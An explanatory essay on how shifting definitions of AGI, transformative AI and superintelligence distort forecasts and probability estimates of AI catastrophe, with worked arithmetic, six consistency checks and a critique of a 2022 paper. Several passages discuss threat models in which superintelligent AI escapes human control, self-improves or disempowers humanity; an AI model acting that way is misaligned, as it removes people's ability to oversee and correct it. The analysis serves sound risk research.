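# Shifting definitions in arguments about AI catastrophe and AI timelines

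## What AI forecasts are forecasts of

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause a catastrophe usually combine a forecast of when some advanced form of AI will arrive with a judgement about what that AI would do. The *target* of a forecast or premise is the AI system, or the effect of AI, whose arrival it concerns. The main targets are artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence, and writers sometimes switch between them within a single argument. *Definitional drift* is a change of target from one step of an argument to the next, whether or not the word changes too.

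Suppose someone argues that AGI is likely by 2035 and that a superintelligence would probably escape human control, so people will probably lose control of AI soon. They could have good grounds for both premises, but the premises are about different kinds of AI. On most definitions, AGI is about as able as a person, while a superintelligence is far more able than any person. The argument has no premise about how likely AGI is to lead to superintelligence, or how long that would take. If superintelligence comes thirty years after AGI, both premises can be true and the conclusion false.

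The premise about superintelligence is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. A driver might have a 5 percent chance of being late for work on an ordinary morning but a 90 percent chance with a flat tyre. To combine a conditional probability with a forecast, one needs a forecast of the event it is conditional on, which for this premise is superintelligence.

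### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread it among computer scientists from 2001. They wanted a name for machines with a wide range of abilities, unlike the "narrow" programs that then filtered spam or played chess. Definitions have multiplied since. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions of the phrase or of closely related concepts. Some require consciousness or similarity to the brain, others require the ability to learn new tasks, and one includes a list of tests, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

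The best-known definition of AGI is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". (Sam Altman, the chief executive, published new principles in 2026 that give AGI less prominence, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).) OpenAI's promise therefore depends on a forecast of AGI, but the definition doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or whether a system must be doing the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues think that economic definitions tend to imply deployment, since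 nobody realises the value until the system is in use. They prefer to count a system as AGI once it has shown the ability.

Their proposal replaces the single threshold with levels. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as or slightly better than an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th and an "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the top level, outperforms everyone. The percentiles for each task include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults.

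Morris and colleagues then place other people's definitions of AGI on this scale. Most existing definitions fit the Competent level, but OpenAI's fits the Exceptional level, two steps higher. Morris and colleagues expect most worries about existential risk to arise at the Exceptional and ASI levels. A forecaster who estimates when Competent AGI will arrive, and then borrows someone else's estimate of the danger from Exceptional AGI, is using "AGI" for two different levels of capability.

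In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took a third approach, based on the psychology of human intelligence. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and vision, and adapt tests made for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these totals are out of date, but the zeros show why a total can mislead. A system could score 90 percent and still be unable to retain anything it learned at work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. The total is not meant as an economic measure and does not directly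 predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is a target of another kind, because its standard definition mentions no ability at all. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three routes, any one of which suffices:

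- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology which then drives such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

The test by jobs and wages concerns ability and cost, so a system could pass it before any employer had bought it. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, but thought a system that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. His forecast of at least a 10 percent chance within twenty years was for the detailed version.

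Other writers kept the term "transformative AI" but changed the threshold. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define it as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50 percent of economically useful work, and they remark that specialists had agreed on no threshold. Their survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 shows how much the threshold matters. They asked when AI systems would together be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave even odds of 50 percent of tasks in 10 years, 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, while the definition requires AI to actually replace workers and change society, which might happen much later.

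Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions of transformative AI. One of them, from Michael Horowitz, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task and "falls short of achieving superintelligence", so it excludes systems that the 50 percent definition expressly includes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest three grades. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would have an effect comparable to that of electricity. Only "radically transformative" AI would match the industrial revolution, so this top grade, rather than the middle one, corresponds to what Karnofsky calls transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Karnofsky wrote, has published a note on the "extremely large magnitude" of what it means by the term, to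 distinguish it from everyday talk of transformative technologies.

### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, is any mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, calls this by far the highest bar among the common terms, but adds that AI might clear it soon after the others if AI systems began to speed up their own improvement.

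Definitions of superintelligence differ in which humans the system must outperform. The top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme is a system that outperforms every individual. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, set a higher standard. Their ASI reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they note that a system at expert level across the board would fall between their AGI and their ASI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee cite Bostrom's book for a definition of superintelligence as a human-level machine that improves itself recursively, which describes how a system becomes superintelligent but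 not how capable it must be.

The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Target | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Ability; on some readings, deployment |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Ability |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult, across ten cognitive domains | Ability |
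| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, rough definition) | A transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect on society |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, test by jobs and wages) | Can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages, at about human cost | Ability and cost |
| Transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Replaces people in at least half of economically useful work | Deployment and effect on society |
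| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Ability |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Outperforms very large groups of experts at virtually everything | Ability, including speed |

These targets could be reached in different orders. Karnofsky pointed out that AI could transform society through a few domains, such as the design of experiments, while lacking many human abilities, in which case transformative AI would come before AGI. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI may prove a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Some authors have defined their own targets for particular arguments, such as Joe Carlsmith's APS systems (AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) and the AI Futures Project's series of milestones from automated coding onwards.

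### Capability, deployment and change in society

Two people can agree on a definition of AGI and still forecast different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability. The transformation of society begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable on a large scale.

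Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, and economists typically forecast its effect on the economy. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right, so the fifteen-year gap between their dates need not be a disagreement. For example, a laboratory could have a system in 2030 that can do most office work, but regulators, insurers and customers might take until the late 2030s to accept it, and firms might need several more years to reorganise around it.

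The evidence on how long the stages take is mixed. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to follow. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, because software spreads over networks that already exist. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough system might shorten the delay by helping with its own deployment. The history of electrification is therefore a reason to expect some delay, but a poor guide to its length.

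The right stage to watch depends on the decision. Safety measures have to be tied to when a capability first exists, because a dangerous one can do harm before any product contains it. Policy on jobs and schools can wait for measurable effects. In RAND's 2024 war games, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Sarma and colleagues add that definitions account for only part of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Writers who take care over definitions can also still be inconsistent. The summary of the RAND report defines HLMI (high-level machine intelligence, the milestone forecast in the main surveys of AI researchers) as machines that outperform people at every task. A later chapter defines it as machines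 that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. This was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and he made it on different grounds. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents.

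Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, complained about this. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and compares Astra's results with the tests people have proposed over the years, from Turing's imitation game to the "coffee test" of working in a strange kitchen. Astra did very well on some proposed tests. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, and nobody had tested it directly on several other proposed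 dimensions of general intelligence.

The AGI Society also noticed confusion about which system the claims concerned. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about Astra than about what OpenAI can build.

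So the date of AGI's arrival could vary widely depending on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified as AGI because the "G" stands for "general". Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, tried Astra and found it fast but without a creative spark. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser's article in *Scientific American*, reports both opinions, along with Agüera y Arcas's remark that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Under the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, strength in one domain cannot make up for a missing ability in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, concludes that the models tested in 2025 fail that standard because it requires parity across all domains.

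Suppose AGI already exists, in whatever sense Huang meant. Then "AGI by 2035" is certain, and so is the first premise of the argument about losing control. But the argument's conclusion is no better supported than before, because all the uncertainty is now in the step from AGI to superintelligence, which the argument leaves out.

### Whether to keep the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that it is time to stop using the term "AGI". In Toner's account, the term always covered a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which did no harm while real systems were far from all of them, because everyone could see the general direction it indicated. If AI's abilities had grown evenly, systems might also have met the various definitions at about the same time. But those abilities grew unevenly, and today's systems meet some people's definitions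 while falling well short of others'. One speaker now uses "AGI" to mean a chatbot with tools, and another uses it to mean an AI that could run a civilisation without people. Toner would rather name the specific milestone that is supposed to make the difference, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Toner concedes that vagueness is harmless in some uses, such as the slang term "AGI-pilled", which describes someone convinced that AI will soon be enormously important and works well enough without a threshold.

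Most people who argue for keeping the term "AGI" want to measure it. Morris and colleagues argue that the concept organises the field's goals, predictions and discussion of risk. They also argue that defining levels of AGI lets rival definitions coexist, much as the agreed levels of driving automation did for self-driving cars. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), another Google DeepMind paper, argues, much as Toner does, that without empirical grounding researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to govern it. It proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, say that intelligence is a continuum and that rough labels are enough as long as a wide gap separates AGI from ASI.

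For forecasting, Toner has the stronger argument. "Competent AGI" or "a score of 100 percent on ten domains" can serve as a target, but the level or the score defines the target, and the term "AGI" adds little. Rough labels are enough for discussing what might lie between AGI and ASI, as Genewein and colleagues do, but forecasters who have to attach a year or a percentage need more precise ones. Toner's case for keeping "superintelligence", that it is still distant enough from present systems to be a useful word, seems weaker. Published definitions already range from beating the best individual to beating tens of thousands of experts at once, so a date forecast for one definition does not apply to the other.

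Toner's advice improves the argument about 2035. Someone who fears a loss of control soon after AGI usually has a mechanism in mind, most often that AI will take over AI research and improve itself quickly. The relevant forecast is then of when AI research will be fully automated. A system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks might arrive years before that or, because these systems' abilities are so uneven, after it.

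## How a change of target distorts a product of probabilities, and six checks

People often estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probability that some advanced AI will arrive by the probability of a catastrophe if it does. If the two probabilities are about different kinds of AI, the product can be too high or too low, and simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### The arithmetic of the error

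Let A be the event that AGI arrives this century, and S the event that superintelligence does. Let D be an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or otherwise. A superintelligence can do whatever an AGI can, so S entails A.

This example uses made-up probabilities. AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving before the century ends. That 50 percent is a *bridge probability*, the probability that developers who have reached one target will reach another within a stated time. The chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if superintelligence arrives and 2 percent if AI stops at AGI.

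Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the century. AGI arrives in 800 of them, and superintelligence follows in 400 of those. Catastrophe happens in 120 of the 400 centuries with superintelligence and in 8 of the 400 with AGI alone. The total is 128 in 1,000, or 12.8 percent. The same calculation as a formula, with the vertical bar read as "given", is:

P(D) = P(S) × P(D|S) + P(A without S) × P(D|A without S)

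= 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128

Now suppose someone forecasts AGI but takes the risk estimate from a discussion of superintelligence. They calculate P(A) × P(D|S) = 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent, which is nearly twice the correct answer. They have applied the 30 percent risk to all 800 centuries with AGI, including the 400 in which superintelligence never came. Those 400 then contribute 120 catastrophes instead of 8, and the extra 112 account for the entire error.

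The general formula follows in two steps. P(A) is the sum of P(S) and P(A without S), so the mistaken product equals P(S) × P(D|S) + P(A without S) × P(D|S). Subtracting the correct answer leaves:

Error = P(A without S) × [P(D|S) − P(D|A without S)]

In the example, the error is 0.4 × 0.28, or 11.2 percentage points. The error is large when AI could easily stop at the weaker target and the stronger target is much more dangerous. It is negative if the weaker target is more dangerous. That could happen if, for instance, people built superintelligence only after learning how to control it, so that most catastrophes came from AGI alone.

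The opposite mistake is to multiply the probability of superintelligence by the risk of catastrophe given AGI. Catastrophe happens in 128 of the 800 centuries with AGI, so P(D|A) is 16 percent. The product is P(S) × P(D|A) = 0.4 × 0.16, or 6.4 percent, which is half the correct answer. The 16 percent already allows for the chance that superintelligence never follows AGI, and multiplying by P(S) counts that chance again. In this set-up, the result is always the correct answer multiplied by the bridge probability.

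These formulas assume that AI weaker than AGI causes no catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. It lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities that create grave risks, and points out that a system could threaten national security yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. Including catastrophes from such systems requires a third term, P(no A) × P(D|no A). In the example, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in a century without AGI would add 0.2 percentage points.

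The 2 percent risk from AGI alone may also be too low. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) grants that superintelligence simplifies the case that AI could in principle destroy humanity's prospects, but argues that an AI could be that dangerous without every ability that superintelligence requires. An AI that is brilliant at engineering but mediocre at poetry would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. If the risk from AGI alone were 20 percent, the correct answer in the example would be 20 percent, and the mistaken answer of 24 percent would be only a little too high.

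### If superintelligence follows quickly

People who expect superintelligence very soon after AGI can reasonably object that the error nearly disappears if AGI is almost certain to lead to superintelligence. There would then be very few cases where a century has AGI but not superintelligence. The table repeats the example with other values for this bridge probability.

| Bridge probability, P(S given A) | Correct P(D) | AGI forecast × risk from superintelligence | Superintelligence forecast × risk from AGI |
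|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 12.8% | 24% | 6.4% |
| 75% | 18.4% | 24% | 13.8% |
| 95% | 22.9% | 24% | 21.7% |
| 99% | 23.8% | 24% | 23.5% |

If the bridge probability is 99 percent, it makes almost no difference which target goes with which number. But that 99 percent is a claim about how technology will develop, and it needs evidence like any other premise.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument explicitly gives a separate premise for each step: human-level AI will come before long, the next level soon after, and the highest level soon after that. The main reason for the last step goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. A machine better than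 humans at designing machines could design a better one than humans can, the better one could improve on itself in turn, and so on.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Anyone who takes a bridge probability from this argument therefore has to estimate the chance of a defeater. Someone who gave 90 percent to each of the two steps and 80 percent to the absence of defeaters would get a bridge probability of about 65 percent. Chalmers also used "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought that years would not be unreasonable. An argument that needs superintelligence within five years of AGI therefore needs a stronger premise than Chalmers's.

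Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good enough grounds for expecting such rapid growth. Good ideas usually become harder to find. Hardware capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry needed enormous increases in staff and money to compensate. Rapid growth also tends to level off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

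These reasons to expect friction count most against the more extreme targets. Thorstad's opponents have in mind machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person, whereas the top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme requires only that a system outperform every individual. So someone could share Thorstad's doubts about a thousandfold increase and still expect a quick move from AGI to that level. The bridge probability depends on the definition, as do the forecasts on either side of it.

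Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to such criticisms in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offer a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. A reader of their draft objected to the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to the computing power available for running AI researchers. In reply, they imagined copying one talented engineer instead of hiring more people. The copies could retrain and specialise, while each new recruit would on average be weaker than the last. The reader answered that a company staffed by copies of one person would share all that person's blind spots. Much of the disagreement about speed depends on which of these views is closer to the truth.

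Superintelligence could also arrive without self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of the step from AGI to ASI. It would require computing power to keep growing through many orders of magnitude. They say that AI improving AI has no historical precedent to which anyone could fit a forecasting model. Capabilities might explode, level off quite soon or do anything in between.

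Some surveys have asked for the bridge probability directly. Müller and Bostrom polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) as a machine able to work in most professions as competently as a typical person, and asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. The medians were 5 and 50 percent among the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers, and 15 and 90 percent among people who had attended conferences on AGI.

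More recent forecasts give a much shorter wait. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus to estimate it. By October 2025 their estimate was 32.6 months. In the second half of 2026 it was 28.1 months, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 117.

Even these forecasters would not give a bridge probability near 1 for a short period. A central estimate of 28 months means roughly even odds that superintelligence takes longer, and the upper end of the range is almost ten years. They could reasonably ignore the difference between an AGI in 2030 and a superintelligence in a forecast that runs to 2100, but not in a claim that people will lose control within two years of AGI.

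If superintelligence follows AGI quickly, the other number in the product changes too. With only a few months between them, people will have had little time to study AGI and make its successor safe, so the danger is probably greater than after thirty years of preparation. The right number to multiply by is then the risk from a superintelligence that arrives soon after AGI, which may be higher than the risk from superintelligence in general.

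### Mismatched dates and outcomes

The same error can occur when the definition of AGI stays the same but the dates differ. Suppose that the chance of AGI is 30 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2070, and that the risk of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is 15 percent. Multiplying the 2040 forecast by that risk gives 4.5 percent, which is the probability of AGI by 2040 followed by catastrophe only if early AGI is as dangerous as late AGI. If the risk is instead 20 percent for AGI by 2040 and 10 percent for AGI between 2040 and 2070, it still averages 15 percent, but the probability of AGI followed by catastrophe is 6 percent for AGI by 2040 and 9 percent for AGI by 2070.

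Forecasters expect the existential risk from AGI to depend on when it arrives. Metaculus displayed a question on this next to the one from casens. In October 2025, its 104 forecasters put the risk at 40 percent if AGI arrives in 2025–2029 and 29 percent if it arrives in 2030–2039.

Two prize competitions made this mistake easy by the way they paired their questions. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) put the chance of AGI at 20 percent by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100, and the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15 percent, conditional on AGI by 2070. It gave no figure for AGI by 2070 and did not multiply the probabilities. A reader who multiplied the 15 percent by one of the AGI figures could get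 3 percent using 2043 or 9 percent using 2100.

The announcement gives enough information to estimate the probability of AGI by 2070. Beckstead, whose probabilities these were, described them as declining roughly linearly over the years to 2100, with about twice as much weight at the start as at the end. That distribution reproduces the 20 percent by 2043 and gives about 42 percent by 2070. Multiplying the 42 percent by the probability of catastrophe conditional on AGI by 2070 gives about 6 percent. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest the following year, and its announcement (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) again paired the probability of AGI by 2043 with the probability of catastrophe conditional on AGI by 2070.

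Outcomes can differ too. *Disempowerment* means that nearly all humans permanently lose control over their future, though they might survive. If superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving and a 30 percent chance of disempowering humanity when it does, the risk of disempowerment is 12 percent. If humanity dies out in a third of those cases, the risk of extinction is 4 percent. Reporting the 12 percent as the risk of extinction triples the estimate, while using the 4 percent as the risk of losing control leaves out every future in which humans survive without power.

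The vocabulary makes a change of target more likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that an article by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and proposes that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of extinction. That would settle the usage for new work but make older estimates easier to misread, since many of them use the wider sense. Estimates for the two senses can be far apart. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, while the estimates of existential risk from the year before were 29 percent or more. These figures differ in deadline and forecasters as well as outcome, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

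### Six checks

These mistakes are easy to miss in prose, but writing out the calculation makes them fairly easy to find. The following checks apply to any argument that combines a forecast of AI with an estimate of what it will do.

1. List the definition, the date and the outcome behind every number. For the Future Fund's 15 percent, the entries are AI that transforms the world as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would, arrival by 2070, and extinction or a drastic loss of potential with no deadline.

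2. Put the full definition in place of the term in every premise, and ask whether each premise still holds (the *substitution check*). In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which complains that writers use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, AGI is an AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can, so "AGI will outwit humanity" becomes "an AI that can do what a human can do will outwit humanity", which is far from obvious.

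3. If reaching X implies having reached Y, make sure that X by a given date is no more probable than Y by that date (the *entailment check*). *ARCHES* defines "prepotent" AI as, roughly, transformative AI that humanity could not stop once someone had deployed it, so a forecaster who gives 20 percent to transformative AI by 2050 cannot give 30 percent to prepotent AI by then.

4. Supply the missing bridge probability and the time gap. Between "AGI by 2035" and "a superintelligence would probably escape control" there should be a premise such as "superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of following within five years of AGI".

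5. Make sure that each condition is exactly the event just forecast. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts gives 2050 as the median year for AGI on the condition that it arrives before 2100, to which they give 80 percent, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent rather than 50.

6. Compute the result by a second route. Metaculus forecasters expect a "weakly general" AI in September 2027, and adding their gap of 28 months puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date they give directly for the first general AI.

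The dates in the last example come from different groups of forecasters (about 1,900 people for general AI and 357 for the gap), and adding their medians gives only an approximate result. Still, dates that put superintelligence before general AI are odd enough to justify rechecking the definitions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out the general principle behind the third and sixth checks. When questions are logically related, their forecasts must satisfy a matching numerical relation. In the simplest case, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. If forecasts violate such a relation, at least one of them must be wrong, but the violation doesn't show which.

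The fourth check takes some care because the time left before a deadline depends on when HLMI arrives. Suppose the deadline is 2060, and use the median answers from Müller and Bostrom's survey. If HLMI arrives in 2030, thirty years remain and the bridge probability is 75 percent. If it arrives in 2058, two years remain and the probability is 10 percent. A forecaster who thinks these two dates equally likely should use the average, about 42 percent. Using 75 percent for every arrival before the deadline would overstate the chance of superintelligence. Each added premise also multiplies the result by another number below 1. Someone who sets many of these numbers a little too low can make almost anything look improbable, an error that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

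### When vagueness is harmless

An argument can use a vague term without going wrong. Chalmers remarks that the exact values of "soon after" and "before long" are not very important. That is true for his argument because its conclusion is only that superintelligence will come within a few centuries, which holds whether each step takes ten years or forty.

When an argument uses numbers, a simple test is to run the calculation twice, with the least and the most demanding definitions that the term allows. If both results lead to the same decision, the vagueness does no harm. A government that would pay for safety research at any risk above 1 percent does not need to choose between the example's 6.4, 12.8 and 24 percent, but an insurer setting a premium would have to.

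A vague target does more harm when something is supposed to happen once AI reaches it. A law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" might take effect years late, or people might argue about whether AGI has already arrived. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends basing policy on three specific capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. It keeps the word "superintelligence" for systems vastly better than people at virtually everything.

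### The checks on a paper from 2022

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) considers whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later. It uses "ASI" for a system much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It introduces transformative AI (TAI) as "a similar concept", and its summary of forecasts has one column for "HLMI / AGI" and another for "ASI / TAI".

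Neither of the two entries in the second column is a direct forecast of ASI. One is Ajeya Cotra's forecast, made when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. AI could transform the world without surpassing the best humans in practically every field, so this entry probably dates superintelligence too early. Estimating how much too early requires a bridge probability from one target to the other.

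For the other entry, a 10 percent chance by 2042 and a 75 percent chance by 2070, McAleese did use a bridge. The dates come from adding two and thirty years to 2040, Müller and Bostrom's median date for HLMI. But the 10 and 75 percent are the chances of superintelligence within two and thirty years of HLMI's arrival, and the respondents gave only even odds that HLMI would exist by 2040. It might arrive later, leaving fewer than thirty years before 2070, or earlier, leaving more than two before 2042. A rough calculation can allow for both using the poll's median dates for HLMI: 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. Interpolating linearly between these points, and between the bridge probabilities, gives about 19 percent for superintelligence by 2042 and between 51 and 64 percent by 2070. So McAleese's 10 percent is too low and the 75 percent is too high.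 The poll also set a lower bar for superintelligence than McAleese did, requiring it to surpass humans only in "most professions".

The risk figures have a similar problem. McAleese lists 18 percent from the same poll as an estimate of how likely ASI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The respondents were judging the long-run impact of HLMI, although Müller and Bostrom put the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". If HLMI leads to superintelligence 75 percent of the time and is harmless otherwise, an 18 percent risk from HLMI means a 24 percent risk from superintelligence. McAleese also lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent for this century. That estimate already includes the chance that dangerous AI never arrives, while the 18 percent is conditional on HLMI arriving.

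None of this much affects the paper's main comparison, which uses other numbers. McAleese guesses that an ASI built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on controlling AI lowers this by about one percentage point. Waiting a year adds only about 0.003 percentage points of risk from hazards that build up over time, such as asteroids and nuclear war. Delay therefore looks worthwhile unless other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit, and that conclusion doesn't depend on when ASI is expected. The date would matter more to a reader who combined McAleese's guess with the table, because if the risk falls by one point a year, it is 32 percent for an ASI built in 2040, Cotra's date for transformative AI, and 2 percent for one built in 2070.

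## The meaning of "intelligence" in the general argument for AI catastrophe

An argument can keep the same word throughout and still change its target if the word has two meanings. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this happens to "intelligence" in the standard argument that AI could end humanity. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

- Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people would be unable to control it (the *singularity claim*).
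- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the *orthogonality thesis*).
- Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

The orthogonality thesis counters the objection that a superintelligence would be too wise to do harm. Bostrom introduced it in 2012 with the example of a brilliant AI that wants only to make paperclips. The thesis concerns *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake.

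Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, an ability like the human one but much greater. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains", uses this sense. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given end. In the standard mathematical model, each possible outcome has a value that is set from outside and that the agent never questions. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

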